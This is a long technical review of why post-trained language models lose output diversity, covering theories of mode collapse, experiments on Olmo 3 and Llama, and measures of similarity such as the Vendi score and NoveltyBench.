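There is also a mismatch between the test and the theory. The formula for γ uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the test estimated α from the average per token. For answers of the same length, the estimate has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the formula. The difference is large. With the three jokes, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the results would be:

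| How α is applied | γ | Probability of joke A |
|---|---|---|
| To the whole answer | 12.4 | 99.8% |
| Per token, in 20-token jokes | 1.57 | 59% |
| Per token, in 200-token jokes | 1.06 | 51% |

The first row can't be realistic. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so raters with that bias would reject nearly all long answers. Kirk and colleagues note that, in practice, RLHF tends to make answers longer.

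The bias could still have a large effect on style. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality per token adds about 0.35 to the reward. At a β of 0.05, this multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 1,100, whatever the answer's length. The estimate could therefore explain why a model almost never writes in an unusual style, but not why one of three similarly likely long jokes would be favoured. These figures assume that the reward model used in training has the same scale as the HelpSteer estimate.

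The theory also uses π_ref both as the measure of familiarity and as the reference model in training. In practice, the reference model has usually already been through SFT. The optimum then combines the probabilities of two different models, and answers that are typical for one may not be typical for the other.

### An objective with a concentrated optimum

Mode collapse may not require typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimal solution to the training objective itself often concentrates probability on a few answers, wherever the rewards come from.

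The optimum depends on rewards divided by β, so when β is small, a slight difference in reward makes one answer far more likely than another. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by only 0.1. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimum makes the better answer e^100 (about 3 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. A trained reward model rarely gives two answers exactly equal rewards, so one answer will nearly always get almost all the probability.

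Training on human preferences can favour an unusual answer if that answer has a higher reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak enough. In one example, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one, about a seventh as likely in the reference model, has a reward of 1. When β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.15, the familiar answer remains more likely after training, but when β is 0.10, the rarer one overtakes it.

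When two answers get exactly the same reward, as often happens in training on checkable tasks, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β. If the reference model wrote one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the trained model should too, so the objective neither creates nor corrects an imbalance between equally good answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was more likely before training.

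The result is more extreme than their formula predicts. At the optimum, the two numbers would keep their original proportions, so the initially less likely one would never become the more common, yet in some runs it did. The training process must have added to the collapse, probably because it reinforces the correct answers the model happens to produce, so a number produced more often is reinforced more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

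GX-Chen and colleagues also changed the rewards to give rarer good answers a bonus. In the formula for typicality bias, this amounts to setting α to −β among the good answers, which makes γ zero and gives every good answer the same probability. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

### When raters disagree

The ratings can also produce collapse if people have different tastes. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. The first answer gets a slightly higher reward. With no KL penalty, a model maximises average reward by giving that answer every time, so the other 49% have no influence on the output.

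The penalty softens this, but usually not enough. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β:

| Raters who prefer answer A | Answer A at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

When the reference model is neutral, training reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1. If the reference model instead names apples 80% of the time, and 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, then with a β of 1 the trained model names apples 90% of the time.

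Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. It doesn't require any error in the reward model, since the table assumes that the rewards match the raters' split exactly. Real reward models can make the collapse worse. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that most disagreements between raters reflected individual taste rather than mistakes. Many developers nevertheless keep only the majority's choice, so if five raters split three to two, the training data records only that the majority's response won. The paper also reports that reward models trained on such labels predict a decisive preference even where the raters were divided.

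Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, also blame the KL penalty for giving majority opinions too much weight. The penalty prevents total collapse, but a single coefficient, β, controls both how far the model can move from the reference and how varied its answers remain. A developer who lowers β to get better answers therefore also makes the model exaggerate every small majority.

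This explanation works best for questions of opinion. Slocum and colleagues illustrate lost variety with three stories about a doctor and a relative, all of which call the doctor Dr. Amelia. It is unlikely that most raters prefer that name. It more probably spreads because it is already typical of the model, or because it happens to appear in stories that raters liked for other reasons.

Collecting more ratings would not solve either problem, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. A shared preference for familiar text and a 51% majority are both facts about the raters, so a larger sample would only measure them more precisely.

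### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations are partly compatible. Typicality bias and divided opinion each produce small differences in reward, and a small β magnifies differences from any source. But the explanations lead to different predictions about which answer a model will favour and when its answers should stay varied.

| Explanation | Answer that gains | When variety should survive |
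|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | The one already likeliest in the base model | Raters give no bonus for familiar text |
| Concentrated optimum | The one with the highest reward, however small its lead | Rewards are equal, or β is large |
| Majority amplification | The one most raters prefer, even if it is unusual | Raters are evenly split |

One experiment could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could collect pairs of jokes that a large panel found equally funny, then train copies of one model on them with the same β, changing only how the winner of each pair is chosen. If a coin toss decides, none of the explanations predicts sharpening, so a collapse would have to come from the training process. If raters decide, researchers could subtract the estimated familiarity bonus from the reward. Variety should then return if typicality bias caused the collapse, and change little if a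 split in taste did.

Existing results fit none of the explanations perfectly. Typicality bias predicts that text-davinci-002 would favour 42, the base model's most likely number, but it favoured 97, and janus found no apparent correlation between the two models' rankings of the numbers. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the replies about bugs, and raising it to 1.9 turned them into nonsense. If training had only sharpened the base model's probabilities, a higher temperature should have restored more variety. But temperature acts on each token and γ on the whole answer, so a higher temperature would not exactly undo the sharpening. The model is also a poor test of any theory about RLHF because OpenAI's method for training it is unknown.

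When Kirk and colleagues increased β, their model's summaries got worse, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. This is a more serious problem for the formulas, which all imply that a large enough β will bring the model back to the reference and restore its variety. The formulas describe the result of perfect training, which this model had evidently not reached.

They also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by sampling 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, which suggests that the reward model alone doesn't cause the loss of variety. This is weak evidence, though, because choosing the best of 16 can make any one summary at most 16 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit.

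Some repetition may simply come from imitating training data, without any rater preferring it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If a model learns such a habit during SFT, the reference model for preference training will already have it, and a story about Elias will then count as typical even though few people would have written one.

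## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Research on mode collapse has focused on preference training, but most assistants go through SFT first. Kirk and colleagues compared a model after RLHF with the same model after SFT, so their experiment couldn't show how much variety SFT had removed. Olmo 3's developers also released the base model, so researchers can measure that loss.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

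### Three routes from one base model

One of the 13 versions is the base model, and the other 12 are trained from it by three routes. The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It starts with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct route produces an assistant that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

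The 15 tasks included summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about contested values. Most had about 500 prompts, and each version answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average distance between the vectors of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage, averaged over all the tasks.

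| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT and hardly changed afterwards. The Instruct line lost 38% of it at SFT and another 23% at DPO. Both kept just over a third of the base model's diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think line lost so much variety at SFT because its examples came from only two models. If those two models were repetitive, a model that imitates them well will be repetitive too. This would fit the thirty identical Monarch answers that Vo and colleagues got from the SFT version of Olmo 3.

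The Instruct line is not a clean comparison, because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. Its diversity fell to 38% of the original and then rose to 62% during the second round of SFT, for a net loss of 38%. Encouragingly, more training on broader data restored some of the variety, but we can't tell from the study what the same data would have done to a fresh base model.

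The two figures for DPO are also hard to compare. DPO removed 23% of the original diversity in the Instruct line but 4% in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little diversity left by then. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on a test of code reasoning but only 2% on a set of real users' requests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO increased diversity, and reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added.

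The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the variety, but most of them also kept the base model's weaknesses. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Training that changes a model very little will preserve its variety. The exception was an RL-Zero model trained longer on code, which solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 2% for the base model. Its answers were at least as varied overall, although its correct programs were somewhat more alike.

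### The same meaning in different words

Post-training made the stories more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. From the base model to the final Think model, their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score based on the number of different phrases in the 16 answers rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express nearly the same content in varied language. For example, all 16 stories might be about a lonely man who finds a letter from his dead wife, but each would use different words.

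Post-training may have raised the wording score partly by stopping the model from repeating itself within a story. The score covers all 16 answers together, so repetition within a single answer lowers it, and base models often get stuck repeating a sentence at low temperatures. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1, its wording score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, while semantic diversity rose only from 0.54 to 0.59.

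Another of their measures checks how often the answers contradict or imply one another. For stories, it fell only from 1.16 to 1.12 in the Think line, which they interpret as a sign that the stories still differ logically. However, the measure compares the first sentence of one story with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on, so two stories with the same plot could easily seem unrelated.

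GPT-4.1 mini, acting as the judge, preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models, whose output is less varied, to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. But the base model is easy to beat because it was never trained to respond to requests. The judge also compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a model for repeating the same story across responses.

The Instruct line already won 93% of these comparisons after SFT, when its semantic diversity was 0.28. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 97% and lowered the diversity to 0.20. Because a win rate this high has little room to rise, the later stages may have improved the stories more than the four-point gain indicates. Comparing the SFT model directly with the final one would better test how much the stories improved as variety fell.

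### Lost ideas or fewer mistakes?

Some loss of variety is harmless. Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times. Eight answers are correct and use two different methods between them, and the other eight are each wrong in a different way. Training that removes the mistakes will make the answers more alike but keep both methods. If the trained model also stops using one of the methods, it has lost something useful.

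Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured how much diversity fell among all answers and how much it fell among correct answers only. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of the loss that removing mistakes can't explain.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as format rules | 83% |
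| Maths (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. The scores listed for the final Think model alone give higher shares, about 70% in maths and 65% on MBPP, though the order of the tasks is the same. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved very few of those problems, which left few correct programs to compare.

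The narrowing among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy, and it means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. With 16 answers per problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 percentage points to the final Think model's 93%. The Think model had less room to improve. But on another maths test, where two models were each right about 49% of the time, the one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting and the other gained 7.

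This split can't be made for stories or contested questions, because they have no answer key. Lost variety is also most likely to be a fault in these tasks. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, both lines lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Answers can also become more alike in structure and tone, so this figure doesn't show whether any opinions disappeared, or which ones.

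### What can one model family show?

The Olmo 3 study shows when variety fell in two training sequences, but it is weaker evidence about why. The Think and Instruct data differ in how many models wrote the examples, whether the examples include reasoning, and whether they teach the model to use software tools. The two sequences also have different starting points. In places, Karouzos and colleagues say only that the loss "co-varies" with the data, but in their abstract they conclude that the data determines it. To establish that, they would have to train copies of one base model on examples that differ only in how many models wrote them.

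Karouzos and colleagues also tested another possible cause, that writing out its reasoning leads a model to the same answer each time. They made the Think models skip the reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks the answers remained just as similar, and the models became less accurate. The researchers conclude that skipping the reasoning never restores variety.

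Their own figures for summaries contradict this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and more than doubled on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. These summaries were much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of mistakes. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning never affects variety.

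*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and found that diversity fell at SFT, again at DPO and again in the final round of reinforcement learning. This supports the finding that SFT and DPO both reduce variety, although the same organisation developed both model families and may have used similar methods. It also suggests that the small recovery in the Think line's last stage is not typical. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which reinforcement learning reduced variety, so the RL-Zero result does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

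The best evidence that SFT itself can reduce variety comes from comparing it with a modified form of training. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), ordinary SFT made stories less varied, especially in larger models, and the modified training prevented most of this loss. It is therefore fairly safe to say that variety can be lost before preference training begins. Whether SFT usually removes more variety than preference training probably depends on the data used in each and on which comes first.

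### Elias in the lighthouse

Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can check whether the model's most frequent answers are simply the most common ones in that data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this for stories in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter thinking version of Olmo 3.

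Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in these stories, so the combined figure was bound to be high. But only 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people posted on Reddit mentioned a lighthouse. The Reddit writers were responding to many different prompts, so this isn't a proper human baseline. Even so, it is hard to believe that half of all people asked for a story would include a lighthouse.

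The four models repeated different names and titles. Elias came mostly from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from Olmo, while Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". *The Ghost Couple* (2026) also found that each family of models has its own recurring invented people, such as Gemini's Aris Thorne and GPT's Elara Voss. Olmo's data may therefore explain little about why Gemini uses the name Elias so often.

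Hamilton and Mimno could compare the stories Olmo wrote with the stories it was trained on. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data, about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The table shows how often three of the words appeared per million words of text.

| Word | Stories Olmo 3 wrote | Stories in its post-training data | Novels published 2007–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,626 | 108 | under 0.1 |
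| Elias | 893 | 53 | 2.7 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 10 | 5.5 |

Olmo used "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often as the stories in its post-training data did. All 11 words except "keeper" were even rarer in the fiction in its pretraining data. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model writes about lighthouses because most of the stories it learned from were about them.

It doesn't rule out every kind of copying, because a model's probabilities depend on the request. Many of the training stories were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, probably written in response to requests for those subjects. Suppose only 1,000 of the 78,958 stories were responses to a bare request such as "Write a story", and 900 of those were set in a lighthouse. Given the same request, a model that copied its data perfectly would set its story in a lighthouse 90% of the time.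 Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction but didn't dominate any topic, which counts against this explanation. But they sorted the stories by topic, not by how specific the request was, so it remains possible.

Another possibility is that the later stages of training amplify a small number of examples. The share of stories with one of the 11 words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This increase is suggestive, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, DPO would have done little to make them more common in the model's output.

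Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that training may teach a model to avoid certain material, which would leave a gentle story about an old man and a lamp as one of the safest options. Much of the fiction in the post-training data features copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content, which Olmo 3 rarely produces. They leave testing this idea for future work. It could explain why the cartoon characters disappeared, but not why lighthouses in particular became so common, since a bakery or a bus station is just as safe.

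Hamilton and Mimno used only a finished model. Someone could run a first test with little compute by giving the same five prompts to the released Olmo 3 base model and to the versions from after SFT and after DPO. If lighthouses were already very common after SFT, preference training could not be the main cause.

### Losing the default and losing the alternative

A model whose default answers lack variety may still be able to give different ones when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes this distinction for questions about values. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one view when the user hasn't specified any. Steerability is a model's ability to take a particular view when the user asks for it, and training can reduce that as well. For example, a model that usually suggests recipes with meat is not much of a problem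 if it switches when the user mentions being vegan, but if it can't switch, its recipes are useless to that user.

Unlike the two studies of Olmo 3, their study was a controlled experiment. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The questions cover six cultural contrasts, such as individualism and collectivism. For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other. They left some questions out of the training, including every question about work or family, and tested the copies on those.

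A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist. A model that ignores the instruction and always makes the same choice therefore scores zero, not 50%. These are the averages for Llama 3.1:

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows instructions for both sides | Recognises both sides |
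|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After extra training in recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The collapse of the default is unsurprising, because every training example favoured the same side. The loss of steerability is more worrying, since no example taught the model to disobey an instruction. Steerability was also lost later. The default had shifted almost completely within a small part of the first pass through the data, but about a tenth of the way through that pass, the model could still follow both instructions on 27% of the questions.

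DPO gives clearer evidence that variety in default answers and steerability are lost separately. When Dierking and colleagues used it on GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default answers lost almost all their variety at every setting. But steerability stayed above 80% when the penalty for moving away from the original model was strongest, and fell below 25% when it was weakest. A developer who checks only default answers would not see this difference.

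They also tried RLHF on Llama 3.1 with raters who disagreed. At the weakest penalty, a 75% majority shifted the default to 93%, about as far as a unanimous panel did (92%). A 55% majority shifted it to 70%. Xiao and colleagues predicted this kind of exaggeration from the theory of preference training.

### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to give the other side's answer because it can't tell which answer that is, or because it can tell but still gives the answer of the side it was trained on. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To tell the two apart, they described one side's values to the model, showed it the two answers and asked which one fitted the description. They counted a question as recognised only if the model was right for both sides.

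Recognition and steerability fell together, and most questions on which steering failed also failed the recognition test. This suggests that the models couldn't produce the alternative. Dierking and colleagues then gave the collapsed Llama models extra training on recognition questions alone. Steerability returned to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. A developer may therefore be able to restore the alternative while keeping a chosen default.

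The test may exaggerate how much the model had forgotten. It offers the same two answers as the training questions, so a model that has learned to always pick the individualist answer will fail even if it can still argue for collectivism. When Llama wrote its own answers, the loss was much smaller. Another model rated how well these answers followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with that side, and the average fell from 6.3 to 5.1. Late in training, the same model could argue for a view in prose but fail to select it from two options.

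The speed of the recovery also suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, which had stopped using it. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition questions are worded so similarly to the steering instructions that practice on one may instead have carried over to the other.

A smaller experiment by Dierking and colleagues weakens the link further. They chose political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans, and trained Llama towards one group's answers. The model became worse at giving each group's answer on request (steerability fell from 46% to 31%) but better at identifying it (recognition rose from 13% to 33%), so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability.

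All these experiments used deliberately one-sided training on a narrow set of questions, with a single run for each setting. Commercial assistants learn from many kinds of data at once, so they may lose much less variety. But Dierking and colleagues cite a study by Sorensen and colleagues in which released assistants were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside artificial training.

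## How alike are models' answers, and how is that measured?

About half of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected mention a lighthouse, which anyone can check by counting. Similarity is usually harder to measure, because two answers can express the same idea in different words, or use nearly the same words for different ideas. Researchers use several measures, and the same answers can look much more alike by one measure than by another.

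### Four measures and five metaphors

Suppose a model gives these five answers to a request for a metaphor about time:

1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a river.
3. Hours flow past like water.
4. Time is a thief.
5. Time is a weaver.

The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that are distinct. The five answers contain 16 pairs of neighbouring words, and 9 of these are distinct, so the score is 56%. The third answer adds four new pairs, although it repeats the idea of the river. "Time is a thief" has a new idea but adds only one new pair, "a thief". The score therefore depends more on wording than on ideas. It also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur.

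Collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. For the nurses at the start, it was the chance that two of them had the same gender. To calculate it, we square each answer's share and add up the squares. If we sort the metaphors by idea, the river has a share of 60% and the thief and the weaver have 20% each:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

The inverse of the collision probability, 1 / 0.44 or about 2.3, is the effective number of answers, meaning the set is as varied as one with 2.3 equally common ideas. Both numbers depend on which answers count as the same. If only identical sentences do, the collision probability falls to 0.28 and the effective number rises to 3.6.

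Small samples also distort the result. The sum of squares includes the chance of drawing one answer twice, but only 3 of the 10 pairs of separate answers share an idea. The effective number can't exceed the number of answers, so a score from five answers isn't directly comparable with one from fifty.

Mean embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the answers' vectors, so it doesn't require sorting the answers. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two answers with the same idea and 0.7 for two with different ideas. The five metaphors then average 0.79. Five answers with different ideas would average 0.7, so 0.79 is much less extreme than it would be on a scale that started at zero.

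Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combine the last two approaches. They put the similarities in a table with one row and one column for each answer, divide every entry by the number of answers, and find the table's eigenvalues, which show how the variety is spread over independent directions and always add up to 1. If λ stands for each eigenvalue in turn, then

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

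If answers are either identical or completely different, each eigenvalue is the share of answers that express one idea. The metaphors' eigenvalues would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their score would be 2.6. But if different ideas have a similarity of 0.7, the score falls to 1.7, and five different ideas would score only 2.4. A Vendi score is therefore reliable only if it is computed from accurate similarities.

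The Vendi score detects some variety that average similarity misses. Suppose four stories are each set in a forest or a city and end happily or sadly. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. If two are sad forest stories and the other two are happy city stories, the set has only two distinct stories. If the stories cover all four combinations, it has four. The average similarity between stories is one third in both cases, but the Vendi score is 2 in the first and 2.8 in the second.

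*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores that give different weight to rare items. For the metaphors sorted by idea, counting every idea equally gives 3, the original Vendi score is 2.6, the inverse collision probability is 2.3, and a score based only on the most common idea is 1.7. The paper recommends a score between the first two for measuring variety and the score based on the most common item for detecting duplicates.

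None of these measures accounts for quality, so a model that produced different gibberish each time could get an excellent score on all of them.

### Models against eight people

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured the variety and quality of models' answers together. They gave 20 models 1,100 requests, ten times each at temperature 1. They wrote 100 of the requests and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names counted as the same.

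To apply this rule automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time, although their appendix gives 71%. Each new answer joins the first group it seems to match, so one false match is enough to keep a new idea from being counted. The counts may therefore be too low for sets of varied answers.

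| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The utility score is based on a quality mark of up to 10 for each new answer and zero for each repeated one. Each answer has 80% of the weight of the one before, as if one in five users stopped after each answer. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but had lower utility than the largest, so many of its answers were evidently poor.

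Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family, though GPT-4o's answers were slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini's. All these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

Eight of the researchers answered the 100 requests they had written, to provide a human baseline. Their answers varied more than eight answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro. They named eight different cars as the best of 2023, while all five GPT-4o answers that Zhang and colleagues print recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, the researchers named seven people, which gives an effective number of 6.4. GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five, which gives an effective number of 1.5.

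Zhang et al. think the answers of eight colleagues from one university underestimate human variety. But the eight knew they were building a test of variety, so they may have avoided obvious answers. One, for example, named a dappled-gray mountain filly Greg. People who didn't know the test's purpose would provide a fairer baseline.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could get varied answers by using different models, even if each model repeats itself. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real ChatGPT conversations and ran more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1, with a setting that cut off the least likely tokens.

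Each of the 25 models in the paper's main results answered each query 50 times. The average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a query was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average similarity between their answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had one of the highest averages, 0.81.

Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The same company makes both, so they may share much of their training. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching" in descriptions of a phone case.

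Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to answers that are equally good. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality. This would matter for preference training, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. But correlations usually fall when researchers remove the best and worst cases, because there is less variation left to predict. The drop therefore doesn't show that reward models are unusually bad at judging good answers.

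### Is a similarity of 0.8 high?

Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers as a baseline, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Most of these pairs answer different queries, so they would differ however repetitive the model is. A metaphor about time, for example, will hardly resemble a description of a phone case. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline, comparing answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared these answers, which came from 43 of the original models.

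| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model, 15 prompts) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clusters of embeddings, 50 prompts) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. The results for different models also look much less alarming, because the lowest average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

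Some of the similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the 20% to 32% in the table with the original paper's figure of 61.2%, which is two to three times as high and is for answers sampled with a method meant to increase variety. The ratio is uncertain because the original text describes 61.2% as a share of pairs, but the figure seems to come from a chart of each query's average similarity. A share of averages isn't comparable with a share of pairs.

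They also asked 15 models, most of them newer, for metaphors on twelve topics. The average similarity within each model's answers was 0.805, so the problem seems to persist in newer models.

Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from the models and how much from answering the same question. The pairs with different ideas don't settle this, because models wrote those too, and any style the models share may already have raised the 0.70.

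### One river and a long tail

The best-known figure in *Artificial Hivemind* shows 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models. It plots each answer's embedding as a point in two dimensions, where the answers form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the plot omits most of them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

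To avoid embeddings, they had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record what each one compared time to. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contain several metaphors.

| Metaphor | 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models | 2,150 answers from 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

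The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, including a sculptor (18.4% in the newer set), a glacier and a candle. The weaver ranks third or lower. Time was also a favourable example for the original paper, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics.

However, the tail of rare metaphors is less useful than it sounds, because most of them appeared only in the 132 answers in the newer set that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Two equal clusters would have had an effective number of 2, so the answers are more concentrated under the corrected description than under the original one.

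People may well choose the river too, since Heraclitus was comparing the world to one 2,500 years ago. A model that gives this answer might be repetitive, or it might be matching human writing accurately. If 85% of people also chose the river, the models' answers would be trite but no less varied than people's.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the tail of rare answers matters for remedies, because a different prompt might bring out alternatives a model already produces. When they tested this, rewording the prompt made the answers' embeddings more varied.

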